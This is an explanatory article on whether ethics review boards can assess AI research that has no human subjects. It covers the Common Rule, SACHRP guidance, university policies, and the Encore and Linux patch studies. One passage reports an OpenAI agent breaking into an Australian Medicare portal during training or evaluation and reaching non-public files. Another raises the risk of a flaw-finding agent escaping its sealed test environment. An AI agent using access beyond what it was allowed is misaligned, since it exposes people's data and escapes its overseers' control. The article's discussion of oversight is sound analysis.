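# Can ethics review bodies assess AI research that involves no human subjects?

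## Ethics review and AI research without human subjects

A research ethics committee (REC) reviews planned research for ethical problems and can approve it, ask for changes or refuse it. Universities, hospitals and some companies run these committees, which are called institutional review boards (IRBs) in the United States. They exist to protect research subjects, such as patients in drug trials or students in psychology experiments. Much research on artificial intelligence involves no such subjects. A team that finds a cheaper way to train a model, or assembles a data set from material already on the web, may never meet, question or observe anybody. The work can still hurt people, during the research or years later. Whether RECs can judge such work is an open question, and institutions from American universities to the Chinese government have answered it differently.

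### Where the committee came from

Ethics review grew out of medical scandals. After the Second World War, the judges who tried Nazi doctors at Nuremberg drew up the Nuremberg Code, ten principles for research on people, including an absolute requirement of voluntary consent. The code placed the main responsibility on the researcher, as the Institute of Medicine noted in *Preserving Public Trust* (2001), and it largely stayed there for two decades. The US government's National Institutes of Health was an early exception. By 1953 it required a review panel's approval for clinical projects at its centre in Bethesda, according to Fordham University's *IRB History*.

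The practice spread only after further abuses. In a 1963 study, researchers in New York injected poor, elderly hospital patients with live cancer cells without their consent. According to the National Academies, reports of this and other cases led the US Public Health Service in 1966 to require every institution holding its grants to set up a review committee. That same year, the physician Henry Beecher published 22 examples of unethical or doubtful studies from mainstream medical journals, including one in which researchers had given hepatitis to children seeking places at a state school. In 1972, the public learned of the Tuskegee study, in which government-backed researchers had followed untreated syphilis in poor Black men in Alabama since the 1930s while letting them believe they were being treated. The study was still running six years after the Public Health Service began requiring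 committees.

Congress responded in 1974 with the National Research Act, which set up a commission to work out the ethics of research on people. *The Belmont Report*, dated April 1979 and available on the website of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), sets out the commission's three principles. Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves, and protecting those who cannot. Beneficence means avoiding harm and maximizing the balance of benefit over harm. Justice means distributing the burdens and rewards of research fairly. The commission used these principles to derive the requirements of informed consent, an assessment of risks and benefits, and fair selection of subjects.

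Consent and selection make no sense without a human subject. Risk assessment could in principle apply without one, and the commission partly recognised this. It accepted that research may affect "society at large", though it expected effects on the immediate subject to "carry special weight". It made researchers and their institutions responsible for anticipating the risks of a particular project, and "members of the larger society" responsible for recognising the long-term risks of new knowledge from science as a whole. The committee's task was to decide whether the risks to subjects were justified, so the commission left the harms of knowledge itself to others.

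### From application to decision

An ordinary review starts when the researcher sends the committee a protocol describing the study's aim and procedures, along with an assessment of the risks and the steps that would reduce them. Details vary by country. The American version is the easiest to follow because it is law, in a regulation called the Common Rule. The text is publicly available as *Protection of Human Subjects* in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations.

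An American board has at least five members. At least one works mainly in science, at least one mainly outside it, and at least one has no other tie to the institution. Members with a conflicting interest in a project do not take part in its review. The board may consult outside experts, who do not vote.

The review process then depends on the project's risk. If a study poses no more than minimal risk and fits a published list of categories, the chair or an experienced member can review it without a meeting. That reviewer may approve the study or require changes but may not reject it. *Ethics Review of AI research* (Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues, 2025), an account of a workshop at the University of Oxford, describes much the same split, with a small group reviewing low-risk studies and the full committee reviewing those that involve, for instance, vulnerable people, deception or a risk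 of harm to participants.

The full board needs a majority of its members at the meeting, including a nonscientist, and a study passes if a majority of those present vote for it. The board tells the researcher in writing whether it has approved the study, requires changes or has rejected it. If it rejects the study, it must give reasons, and the researcher may reply. Officials of the institution can block a study that the board has approved, but they cannot approve one that it has rejected.

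Oversight is supposed to continue after approval. At least once a year, the board reviews research that needed a full board meeting, unless the study has reached data analysis. Researchers must get the board's approval before making changes. The board can suspend a study that breaks its conditions or has caused unexpected serious harm to subjects. In practice, committees often neglect continuing review because they lack resources, as the World Health Organization (WHO) reported in *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026).

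### What AI research without human subjects covers

Ethics committees have traditionally reviewed projects in which researchers interact with people, alter their surroundings or use data that identifies them. Much AI research does none of this. Some researchers look for better ways to build and train models. This work overlaps with capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems do more, or do it more cheaply. Other researchers gather data sets from public material such as web pages, photographs and computer code. Teams also release finished models for others to use or download, which is as much a decision about publication as a piece of research.

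"Without human subjects" is a legal classification, and research that fits it often still depends on people. WHO gives the example of a model that learns to detect breast cancer from mammograms. Researchers can train it on patients' mammograms that hospitals have already collected and test it against diagnoses that doctors have already made, so no patient takes part. Many projects also pay online workers to clean and label data, and it is unclear whether those workers count as participants. Countries also draw the line in different places. American rules exclude research on health records stripped of names and other identifiers, while the Indian Council of Medical Research requires ethics review for the use of health data sets, so the same project may count as human-subjects research in India but not in the United States.

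### Two kinds of harm

Conduct harm is caused by carrying out the research. Downstream harm arises later, when others use or build on the results. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) make nearly the same distinction in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*. They call the effects of the research process "narrow" impacts, and use "broad" impacts to cover both those effects and possible future consequences.

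One case of conduct harm occurred in Australia on June 18, 2026, when an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself, using software tools) broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government says the agent reached non-public files as well as public ones, according to Coker (2026), *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. OpenAI says it discovered the break-in in mid-August while reviewing earlier training and evaluation activity, and it told the government on September 10, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). No Australian was the subject of an experiment, so a reviewer who asked only about human subjects would have had nothing to ask. But someone could have asked beforehand what the agent could reach and who was watching it.

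WHO gives an example of downstream harm involving a set of chest X-rays from New Zealand. A public health service gave a researcher access to the images, with a university ethics committee's approval. The researcher removed the identifying details and shared the collection with scientists around the world under a data agreement. A later project using this and other collections showed that individual X-rays could be linked to one another, so anyone who also held identified data on the same patients could work out whose images they were. The hosting platforms then received a request to take the collection down. WHO does not report that anyone was identified, so the harm is that patients were exposed to this risk. The ethics committee had reviewed the original project, but the weakness emerged only when other people worked on the data.

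The research team controls conduct harm, so a reviewer can reduce it by attaching conditions to the plan, such as cutting the agent off from the internet or having a person monitor it. Downstream harm depends on the choices of people outside the team, so a reviewer can do little beyond asking for limits on who receives the results or refusing the project.

### Three sample projects and five questions

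Three invented projects allow a comparison of different review bodies on the same material.

- The training method. A university group devises a way to train a language model to the same standard with much less computing, and plans to publish it. The experiments use standard text and the university's own machines, so conduct harm is close to nil. Any downstream harm is diffuse. Model-building becomes cheaper for everyone, including people who would build models for fraud or surveillance.
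- The face data set. Researchers copy photographs of people from public web pages, sort them by person and release the collection for training face-recognition systems. The people in the pictures have not agreed to this. Police forces, shops and stalkers might all use what others build with it. Of the three this is the borderline case, since whether the people pictured are human subjects depends on how the law treats public photographs.
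- The flaw-finding agent. A laboratory trains an AI agent to find security flaws in software and tests it in a sealed environment, a group of computers with no connection to the outside. The conduct harm to worry about is a leak in the seal. Downstream, the work is dual-use research, meaning that its results can serve both beneficial and harmful ends: a skill that lets defenders repair a program also lets attackers break into it.

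Five questions apply to every body that might review them.

1. Jurisdiction. Does the project fall within the body's remit, that is, the kinds of research and the kinds of harm that it may or must consider?
2. Information and timing. What do the reviewers see, and at what stage of the work?
3. Standard of judgement. By what test do they decide that a project is acceptable?
4. Power. Can they change the work or stop it?
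5. Evidence of effect. What shows that they ever did?

Prunkl and colleagues compared four ethics review arrangements as they stood in 2021. American-style review boards acted early but considered only human-subjects research and its direct effects. Certain computing conferences that ran their own ethics checks also considered only direct effects, and did so late in the research process. Research funders acted early, covered every kind of research and asked about wider consequences, but mostly asked applicants to describe the good ones. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, had begun asking nearly all authors about both good and bad consequences, but only after the research was finished. None of the four combined early review, broad scope and real attention to later harm.

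Reviewers also have the most power over a project early on, when they know the least about its risks. Before a project begins, they can still redesign it or turn it down, but WHO criticizes committees for reviewing too early, because many risks of AI research appear only in its last stages or after others have applied it. Rejecting a finished paper on a training method prevents less harm, because the researchers still know how the method works. Even a committee that regularly refuses projects may prevent nothing if a company does the same work.

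### Two starting views

Some people think ethics committees are the wrong bodies to assess this research because they lack the remit and the foresight. Much of the support for this view comes from WHO, although WHO wants to strengthen committees, not bypass them. Members often lack the technical knowledge to judge AI projects, especially their later social effects. Many are volunteers with little time, and review can become box-ticking. WHO also warns that a wider mandate could overwhelm committees because researchers can now produce studies so quickly. Prunkl and colleagues argue that predicting the effects of research takes social-science expertise as well as technical skill, and that a shallow attempt may create "a false sense of security". They cite a British trial in which nanoscientists had to list the risks of their proposals and none named a future effect on society. Some researchers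 at the Oxford workshop also feared that committees would overreact to a proposal merely because it mentions AI.

Others favour committee review because the alternative is usually that researchers judge their own work. That was roughly the position before 1966, and committees exist because of what happened in those years. In *Looking before we leap?*, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body concerned with data and AI, calls the present scope of committees insufficient for AI and data science and treats their restriction to human subjects as a defect to repair. It values committees because they examine research before it starts and can reject a proposal unless its design changes. Participants in the Oxford workshop generally agreed that existing structures were a good basis for reviewing AI research, provided the university added specialist advisers, faster decisions and periodic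 re-review. Their agreement should be treated with some caution, because they were committee members and researchers, several of whom had already been through the process, and the principles they were defending centre on protecting research participants.

WHO warns against having no check at all, citing the case of DeepMind, Google's AI company, which received identifiable patient records from Britain's National Health Service without explicit consent or ethics committee review. The case is good evidence that skipping review can go badly, but weaker evidence for extending review to the training method, because committees already know how to handle identifiable patient records.

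The objection about remit is the easier of the two to answer, because whoever writes a committee's rules can change them. WHO describes one committee whose members asked wider questions once they had a project to review. The project was a plan to build a predictive model using the faces and blood of dead people, and they asked what else the algorithm might do in future and whether anyone meant to sell it. The objection about foresight is harder to answer, because changing the rules won't give members foresight. A weak review is also not necessarily better than none if approval reassures people who would otherwise have kept looking for problems.

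How much this matters depends on the project. A reviewer who knows some computer security could help judge whether the flaw-finding agent's test environment is sealed. It is much less clear whether anyone, expert or not, could predict at the proposal stage who will use a cheaper training method. WHO proposes sharing the work, with funders, journals and data access committees doing some of what ethics committees cannot.

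## American institutional review boards and the Common Rule

An American IRB can weigh the risks of an AI project only if the project legally counts as research, involves a human subject, and is not exempt. Most AI research that recruits nobody has no human subject in the legal sense, and much of the rest is exempt. For the few projects left, the Common Rule limits which harms the board may consider.

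The Common Rule covers research that a federal agency conducts, funds or otherwise regulates, so a company that trains a model with its own money is normally outside it. According to the eCFR text, an agency head can extend some or all of the rule to research that the agency funds or regulates but that the rule does not otherwise cover. A science agency could therefore send its AI grants to IRBs without a change in the law, although the boards would be applying criteria written almost entirely about human subjects.

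### Is it research?

The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Pratt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Subjects Research*, a talk from the IRB office of the University of California San Diego, gave the example of a chatbot that teaches French. Building one purely for personal use is probably not research, but building one to teach anybody probably is. Published AI work nearly always meets the definition.

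Some developers have argued that collecting data only to train or check an algorithm produces no general knowledge. The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), a panel that advised the head of HHS, considered this argument in *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022). SACHRP accepted it where the algorithm will be applied only to the original data. If the developers mean to use the tool on other people or on future data, SACHRP regarded the work as research and would give it the same oversight as the development of a new diagnostic test.

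The rule excludes several activities, including authorised operations in support of defence or intelligence. It also doesn't cover ordinary business use. In Relias Media's *IRBs Are Reviewing Artificial Intelligence Research, Outside Expertise Needed*, Brian Jackson, a pathologist at the University of Utah, gave the example of an algorithm that hospitals used to identify patients with complex health needs. It underestimated the future needs of Black patients. No IRB oversaw it because the hospitals were managing cases, not doing research.

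### Is there a human subject?

A living individual is a human subject if a researcher obtains information about them through intervention or interaction and then uses or analyses it. They are also a human subject if a researcher obtains, uses or generates identifiable private information about them, even without meeting them. Information is private if the person could reasonably expect that nobody was recording it, or gave it for a specific purpose and could reasonably expect it not to be made public, as with a medical record. It is identifiable if the researcher knows whose it is or can readily find out.

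Pratt gives two examples of research that can fall outside the Common Rule's definition of human subjects research. A survey of farm workers about the farm's antibiotics policy involves interaction, but the information may be about the farm rather than the workers. Training an algorithm on a de-identified data set has no human subjects, because it involves no contact with people and no information that is both private and identifiable. The Congressional Research Service (2026) confirms that such work is still outside the rule.

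SACHRP doubted that removing names still protects people, because researchers can now combine data sets and infer things that people never disclosed. The committee wondered whether this creates "virtual subjects" whom researchers can study without any obligations under the rule. The rule required federal agencies to re-examine the meaning of "identifiable" within a year and at least every four years after that. In October 2022, SACHRP said the re-examination was overdue.

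Medical AI is subject to stricter rules because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own regulations. Those regulations do not distinguish between identifiable and anonymous data, according to NIH's *Research Involving Super Intelligence* (the title follows an executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage). A project that analyses human data to detect people likely to develop a disease therefore needs board review even if every record is anonymous, and even while the model is still being trained. A language model trained on the same records for a non-medical purpose might not need review.

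### The crowdworkers

Under the Common Rule, whether crowdworkers, the people paid online to write or label data for AI projects, are human subjects depends on whether researchers collect information about them. Kaushik, Lipton and London argue in *Resolving the Human-subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* that workers who label a training set are doing the researchers' own job, and should not count as subjects if a researcher labelling the same sentences would not. They consider workers clearly to be subjects in a study where each wrote seven truths and seven lies and the researchers then analysed how deception varied with age and gender.

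Universities differ on what counts as human-subjects research. Whittier College tells its researchers that interviews about things, products or policies may not count. Loyola University counts any project that gathers data through interaction with people and publishes it. Researchers have studied how consistently boards judge similar cases, but this difference is already present in the universities' written policies.

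Kaushik and colleagues cite a count by Shmueli and colleagues of 703 crowdsourcing papers that appeared at the top language-processing venues between 2015 and 2020. Only 14 of them, about 2%, mentioned IRB review or an exemption. Language researchers therefore seldom reported board review, even when they had paid people to produce their data, though some may have gone to a board without mentioning it. If Kaushik and colleagues are right about labelling, many of the other 689 papers did not need board review. The count also covers only research in which people took part, so it does not show how often boards review work without human participants.

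The same paper describes a loophole that matters more for AI data sets in general. Suppose one team collects text from workers and releases it with anonymous identifiers, but never analyses the workers. A second team downloads the collection and trains a model to predict which worker wrote each text. Possibly neither team needs board review, although a single team doing both would have needed it and the workers' exposure is the same in either case.

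### Is it exempt?

Some research that involves human subjects is exempt from most of the rule. Of the eight exempt categories, the important one for AI covers "secondary research", the reuse of information collected for another purpose. Reuse is exempt if the identifiable information is publicly available. It is also exempt if the researcher records the information so that nobody can readily tell whose it is, never contacts the subjects and does not try to re-identify them. SACHRP thought these two grounds could cover much AI research.

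The public-information exemption covers identifiable *private* information that is publicly available, which is close to a contradiction on an ordinary reading. SACHRP also pointed out that people now have to put information online to take part in ordinary life, and patients have to provide it to get medical care, so its availability is poor evidence that they agreed to research. The committee noted that the exemptions were written before big data and AI were common. It did not call them wrong, but concluded that much AI research is "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective" of the people whose data it uses.

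Kaushik and colleagues say that researchers cannot declare their own work exempt because a board has to certify it. But the provision they cite mentions exempt research only when the exemption requires a limited board review, so it supports their claim less firmly than they suggest.

Few AI data projects need an ordinary review, which is required only for those using private, identifiable information that is neither public nor already covered by another privacy regime, such as the health-records law HIPAA. SACHRP expected that even these projects would usually count as minimal risk, go to a single reviewer instead of the full board, and qualify for a waiver of consent.

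### What the board may weigh

A board that does review a project must find that the risks to subjects are reasonable in relation to the benefits to subjects and the importance of the knowledge that the research may produce. Under the same provision, the board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy, to be among the research risks it is responsible for reviewing.

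Under the Common Rule, boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in research, such as effects on public policy, among the risks they review. This puts into law the Belmont Report's view that the long-term risks of new knowledge are a matter for society at large. The choice of public policy as the example suggests a worry that boards would block studies whose conclusions they disliked. There is a decent argument for the rule, since a board that could refuse a project over its possible social effects would have a great deal of power over what universities study, and would mostly be guessing about those effects.

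The weakness is that the limit applies only to harms. In its July 2022 opinion, on the HHS website, SACHRP noted that both the approval criteria and the consent rules treat harms and benefits differently. Researchers must tell subjects about foreseeable risks to themselves, but about benefits "to the subject or to others". A face-recognition study can therefore count its value to the whole public, while a board has no corresponding way to count the harm to people whom the system later misidentifies. SACHRP thought AI research gained from this because its most important harms fall on groups. It expected most boards to read the long-range clause as ruling out protection against profiling or the reinforcement of existing bias.

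The Common Rule mentions people other than subjects in one place, where it requires boards to have procedures for promptly reporting unanticipated problems involving risks "to subjects or others". This requirement applies after something has gone wrong in a study the board already oversees, and the approval criteria contain nothing similar.

### Are boards "legally prohibited" from considering downstream harm?

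Margaret Levi, who helped design Stanford's Ethics and Society Review to address this gap, told Relias Media that IRBs "are legally prohibited from considering the ethical implications and downstream consequences" of research. Her claim is partly correct.

For research that the Common Rule covers, the long-range clause keeps downstream harm out of the board's weighing of risks and benefits. SACHRP called the clause a prohibition, and a cautious board would treat it as one, although it uses "should not" where the section's main command uses "shall". The clause does not exclude all "ethical implications", because boards routinely consider consent, privacy and the fair selection of subjects, which are ethical matters.

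IRBs do not consider the downstream harm of research without human subjects because nobody has given them that job. The Common Rule's clause against considering long-range effects does not apply to such research. The clause is part of the criteria for approving "research covered by this policy", and a project with no subjects is not covered. On this reading, a university could ask its IRB to weigh the social effects of a new training method, under the university's own policy, without breaking the Common Rule. The board would have more freedom there than in reviewing a drug trial.

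Reformers who wanted federal law to deal with downstream harm from AI research would have to change both the definition of a human subject and the long-range clause. If they only repealed the clause, boards still would not review projects without human subjects. Widening the definition would bring more projects before boards, but the clause would still stop boards from weighing the harms that most concern critics of AI research.

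### Federal guidance since 2022

SACHRP asked HHS to revisit identifiability, to draw a better line between public and private, and to consider harms to groups when it funds AI research. HHS terminated the committee effective March 31, 2025, though its opinions, which were never binding, remain on the department's website. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which oversees IRBs for HHS, explored the subject at a workshop recorded in *The Evolving Landscape of Human Research with AI* (2024). The office has since shrunk to about 10 staff, compared with about 40 at full strength, according to Public Citizen, an advocacy group critical of the cuts.

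Current NIH guidance applies the existing test to AI projects, which need board review if they meet the Common Rule's definition of human-subjects research or the FDA's definition of a clinical investigation. In June 2026 the eCFR still listed the Common Rule's sections under the same headings. HHS has given notice of a new rule, which Gill (2026), in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*, describes as intended to reduce the burden on researchers. Gill is hostile to the plan, and the final text could differ, but a deregulatory rule is unlikely to extend review to research without human subjects.

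### What an institution may add

The Common Rule sets a minimum. University officials can block a project that a review board has approved, and the rule does not limit them to the risks the board may consider. A university can also review research that the rule does not cover.

Marymount University, in Virginia, has the broadest written policy. Under a manual approved in August 2025, any research using AI or machine learning needs IRB review "regardless of human subject involvement" (*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*). The requirement settles the question of jurisdiction, and even covers the training method, but what the board does next is much less clear. The university's *IRB Manual Major Changes Summary* (2025) mentions de-identification and group harms, and adds that most projects qualify for exemption. However, exemptions are categories of human-subjects research, with conditions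 about subjects and their data, so they do not fit a project with no subjects. Marymount may mean that the board will review most projects briefly and let them proceed. That would be useful, because it would give the university a record of its AI research and a chance to notice anything unusual, but neither document sets a test by which the board could refuse a project for its effects on society.

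In August 2025, the University of Washington changed its reading of "human subject" to cover some AI research on de-identified data, because others might re-identify the people in the data. The change applies to studies led by its medical school that use the medical system's patients or data. Researchers submit a supplement on the AI system, and the board reviews one stage of development at a time, from early discovery through testing to use with patients. Each new stage needs a new application or an amendment. Reviewing projects in stages is a sensible answer to the complaint that committees see AI projects too early to judge them, though it relies on a project having distinct stages and one institution running them all.

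Emory University (2026) added expertise to its board's review process without changing the board's legal remit. Researchers fill in a form that separates conventional machine learning from advanced AI, and a specialist advises the board when a study raises concerns that require one.

SACHRP thought institutions should address harms to the communities they serve, but warned that many of the harms extend far beyond any one university, and that leaving each university to set its own rules would protect some people much better than others. A researcher whose project Marymount's board rejected could also, in principle, do the same work at a university without such a rule.

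### The three sample projects

The work on the training method is research, since the group plans to publish something that others can use. It involves no human subjects, because the researchers neither contact anyone nor handle private information. If the training text included somebody's name and opinions, the public-information exemption would probably apply. A board following the federal rule would therefore not review the project. Even if it did, the main worry is that cheaper models also help people who commit fraud, and the clause excludes long-range effects of that kind. At Marymount the group would have to submit the project, and would most likely get it back quickly.

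The face data set comes closer to involving human subjects. The people pictured are mostly living, and sorting the photographs by person makes those people easier to identify. SACHRP considered almost this case when it asked whether faces scraped from websites are "about" the people they show, and it concluded that the rule was not intended to apply so fine a test. The obstacle is the requirement that the information be private. It is hard to argue that people expected a photograph on an open web page to stay out of public view, and if the photograph isn't private, there is no human subject. A board could disagree, for instance because a friend had posted the picture without asking. The project would then involve human subjects but would almost certainly be exempt, because the pictures are publicly available. Either way, the researchers can release the collection without an ordinary review.

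If a stricter university reviewed the project anyway under the federal criteria, its board could ask about the privacy of the people pictured, and might insist on removing names or vetting those who download the collection. The board would have trouble counting later police use against the project. A stalker who used the collection to find someone in it is a harder case, because the harm would fall on a subject but would come from someone else's application of the research.

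Work on the flaw-finding agent also counts as research, unless it forms part of an authorised defence or intelligence operation. The rule would not cover a private laboratory working without federal money. At a university with federal funding, the board would find that the agent studies software and that the experiment uses no information about any person, so it would have no reason to ask how well the researchers had sealed the test environment. If the agent broke out and copied patients' records, the researchers would arguably have obtained identifiable private information, and the study might accidentally involve human subjects. By then it would be too late for a review meant to take place beforehand. Boards have judged real computing projects that affected strangers to be outside their remit, including Encore, which measured web censorship through the browsers of unwitting visitors, and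 a study that submitted deliberately flawed patches to Linux.

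## Two computing studies that boards found outside their remit

Encore and the Linux patch study were not AI research. They are useful here because AI teams whose work has no obvious human subjects seldom consult a review board, which leaves few decisions to examine. The boards' decisions on these two studies are public, as are the researchers' defence and their critics' replies. These records make it possible to distinguish three ways review can fail: the rules may not cover the harm, the board may misread the rules, or the researchers may tell the board too little.

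### Encore

Many governments block parts of the web. To find out which parts, researchers usually need people in the country to install special software, which few will do and which can put them in danger. *Encore* (Burnett and Feamster, 2015) described a way to measure blocking without these volunteers. A website's owner adds one line of code to a page. When somebody opens the page, the code makes their browser request an item from a site that a government may be blocking, and reports to the researchers whether the request succeeded. The visitor notices nothing. At least 17 site owners installed the code, and by January 2015 the researchers had collected 141,626 measurements from 88,260 internet addresses in 170 countries, including China and Iran.

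A censor may log the request and conclude that the visitor was looking for banned material. Narayanan and Zevenbergen, in *No Encore for Encore?*, thought this risk depended on the site. Ordinary web pages constantly contact Facebook through its embedded buttons, so one more request would hardly stand out, but repeated requests to a banned religious site might. They found little information on how often governments punish people for trying to open a blocked page. Burnett and Feamster themselves wrote that Encore was "clearly capable of exposing its users to some level of risk".

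The researchers first discussed Encore informally with Georgia Tech's board and were told that it was not human-subjects research and needed no formal review. They began collecting data in March 2014, using a list of more than 300 web addresses. That September, after sceptical comments from reviewers at another conference, they asked for a formal review, and the board declined to review it. Princeton's board took the same view in February 2015, after Feamster had moved there. According to the researchers, the boards' reason was that Encore did not collect or analyse personally identifiable information.

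The project did become safer, but a board was not the cause. Soon after the launch Ben Zevenbergen, then a graduate student, questioned the researchers about the risk to people in repressive countries, according to the textbook *Bit by Bit*. In May 2014 they cut the list to a few sites, and the tests of real censorship that they published covered only Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. (Zevenbergen later wrote the analysis with Narayanan, so he was assessing a project that he had helped to change.)

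The problem lies mostly in the Common Rule's definition of a human subject, which requires the information to be about the person. Encore's data were arguably about the censors' filters. If so, no level of danger to the visitor would make the visitor a subject. Narayanan and Zevenbergen suggest that the people who wrote the definition had medical and behavioural research in mind and probably did not foresee a study that leads someone else, in this case a censor, to collect data on the person.

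The boards' reading was questionable too. Besides identifiable private information, the definition of a human subject covers intervention, which includes manipulating a person's surroundings for research. Making a stranger's browser contact a blocked site seems to fit that description. The boards could have replied that the data still were not about the stranger, but the reason the researchers report for the boards' decisions doesn't include that argument. Even identifiability was debatable, because Encore received visitors' internet addresses. Narayanan and Zevenbergen note that one office of HHS treats such addresses as identifiers under health-privacy law, while OHRP had issued no formal position.

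The researchers consulted the boards three times and published the dates, and nothing suggests that they hid anything from either board. But only the informal talks took place before the team started using its original list. The team had already dropped the riskier addresses by the time either board gave a formal answer.

Burnett and Feamster also defended running the study without consent. They argued that explaining browser requests to people in many languages was impractical and would shrink the study so much that researchers would again depend on activists taking serious risks. They also argued that consent does not make anyone safer and could remove a visitor's ability to deny having known about the request. They preferred to reduce the risk itself. The argument about denial is weak because, as Narayanan and Zevenbergen reply, denial helps only where a court would listen. The argument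 for reducing risk is better, and the shorter list supports it, but shortening the list did not help people whose browsers had already made requests from the longer one.

The paper went to SIGCOMM, a leading conference on computer networks. Its programme committee, the researchers who choose the papers, objected that people living under censorship would probably refuse to take part if anyone asked them. After a heated debate, the committee accepted the paper but printed a statement above it that endorsed neither the technique nor the experiments. In the statement, the committee said it would have rejected the paper unread if the authors had not consulted their boards, or if a board had found the work unethical. But the boards "did not flag the research as unethical", so the committee considered the paper. The boards had decided that the project's ethics were not theirs to judge, and the committee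 treated that as a kind of clearance.

### The Linux patches

Linux is a free operating system to which anyone may submit code changes, called patches. Developers known as maintainers review patches before adding them. In August 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested this review by sending maintainers three patches that appeared to fix small problems but contained new flaws. They used anonymous email addresses and told nobody that it was an experiment. The maintainers rejected all three patches, though not necessarily because of the flaws.

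That detail comes from a statement by the programme committee of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference (IEEE S&P, 2021). The committee had accepted the paper, whose ratings put it in the top 5% of submissions. One reviewer briefly raised an ethical concern, but nobody pursued it. In November 2020 the authors posted the abstract on Twitter, and several people objected that the study was research on human beings. The committee's chairs then asked the authors to consult their university's board. The board determined that the study was not human-subjects research, and the chairs kept the paper.

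The maintainers reacted angrily the following April, after the same group sent more patches from a different project. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases of Linux, banned the whole university from contributing, and its computer science department suspended the research as soon as it learned the details, according to the University of Minnesota's *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research* (2021). Developers then reviewed the university's earlier contributions, 435 of them according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*. A reader commenting on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) counted 85 developers thanked in the final report for this work.

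Some of the anger was misdirected, because the group had sent the April patches in good faith, though they were poor. The kernel developer Machek (2021) pointed out on the mailing list that the only deception had been in 2020, and asked whether the Linux developers owed the university an apology too. In a May message headed *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (2021), Kees Cook, who had circulated the report, thanked Lu for the group's apology and for its earlier work on fixing bugs.

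By then, Wu and Lu (2021) had withdrawn the paper. They did so on April 26, after the conference's programme committee had reopened the case but before its planned vote on retraction. They did not want to benefit from an improperly conducted study or have others copy its method.

What the researchers told the board, and when, matters most in this case. The committee read the documents they had sent to their university and found potential problems in how they described the experiment. It concluded that they had given the board too little detail. The researchers also sent the documents after the experiment was over, so even a perfect decision by the board could not have spared the maintainers anything. The committee admitted that its chairs had been wrong to offer a late consultation instead of requiring a decision before the study began.

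It is harder to say whether the board misread the rule. The researchers certainly interacted with people, but it is unclear whether they gathered information about the maintainers or only about the patching process, much as a survey of farm workers may be about the farm. The programme committee's members exchanged more than 170 messages and comments about the case and still disagreed. It is hard to blame a board working from a thin description for its decision when specialists with the full file could not settle the question.

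The rule would have worked fairly well for the maintainers if the board had taken the case, because boards are used to studies that deceive participants and can require researchers to tell them the truth afterwards. It does much less for Linux users, who would have suffered the consequences if a flawed patch had been accepted but were not subjects under any interpretation of the rule.

The University of Minnesota's *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021) is mainly an apology, but it also contains the researchers' defence. They said they had not asked permission because maintainers who knew about the study would have watched for the patches. They also said that their aim was to make Linux safer, that no flawed patch entered the code, and that they had reported their findings to the community before submitting the paper. Every study that uses deception faces this difficulty about permission,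 but there were ways around it. The programme committee thought that a controlled experiment on a simulated project would have been at least as valuable scientifically and much less likely to do harm. Wu and Lu accepted in their withdrawal letter that they should have sought approval from the community's leaders, who could have agreed without warning each reviewer.

The Linux developers have since closed off that second route. The Linux kernel community's *Researcher Guidelines* require researchers to get explicit agreement from each developer they experiment on, and state that developers have not consented to receiving deliberately flawed patches. The community still welcomes research on its public code and mailing lists. The developers' rule is clearer than the one the board had to apply, but they can enforce it only by refusing to work with people who break it.

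### What security conferences changed

The programme committee judged the Linux paper using the Menlo Report, 2012 guidance that adapts the Belmont principles to computing. Under the report, researchers should consider people who are affected by a study without being its subjects, whom the Common Rule does not cover. Whether or not they thought the study involved human subjects, the committee's members had no doubt that it had violated the autonomy of the people it affected.

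IEEE S&P announced a standing ethics committee for its 2022 meeting, following the example of the machine-learning conference ICLR, and said the members would have backgrounds in fields such as human-subjects research. The committee would review any paper that its authors or a reviewer marked as raising serious concerns. It could reject a paper regardless of technical merit, and a board's approval would not exempt anyone. That last provision corrects the mistake, made with Encore and repeated with Linux, of treating a board's finding that a study was outside its remit as a judgment on the study's ethics.

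In *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues studied how the four leading security conferences now handle ethics review, using their calls for papers and interviews with 20 researchers. USENIX Security also set up an ethics committee in 2022, initially an informal group of 15 experienced reviewers, and NDSS has one as well. The fourth conference, CCS, leaves ethics concerns to its subject-area chairs. Typically one or two committee members look at a flagged paper, question the authors and make a recommendation. Committee chairs interviewed for the study said the programme chairs make the final decision, so these committees have less power in practice than IEEE S&P promised in 2021.

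Interviewees named the Linux paper more often than any other as a reason for the change, though one senior researcher called it only "a catalyst" for a shift already under way. Others pointed out that researchers in many countries have no ethics board to ask.

The conferences have clearly changed what authors write. Words related to ethics were largely absent in the late 2000s but appeared in about 22% of the papers that the four conferences accepted in 2024. In 2025 USENIX Security made an ethics section compulsory, and in the first round it rejected over 20% of submissions, mainly because the section was missing. A conference can therefore enforce a requirement to write about ethics, but this is poor evidence that the research got better. Several interviewees feared that stricter rules would produce box-ticking, with authors having a language model write the section.

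The committees also review work after it is finished. Narayanan and Zevenbergen criticised programme committees for this in 2015, and added that members rarely knew much about research ethics and that each year's committee disbanded, taking its experience with it. A standing committee with the right members can solve the last two problems. It can also make later teams more careful, but it cannot protect people in an experiment that has already happened. Some security researchers have therefore proposed registering studies in advance or creating shared boards to review them early.

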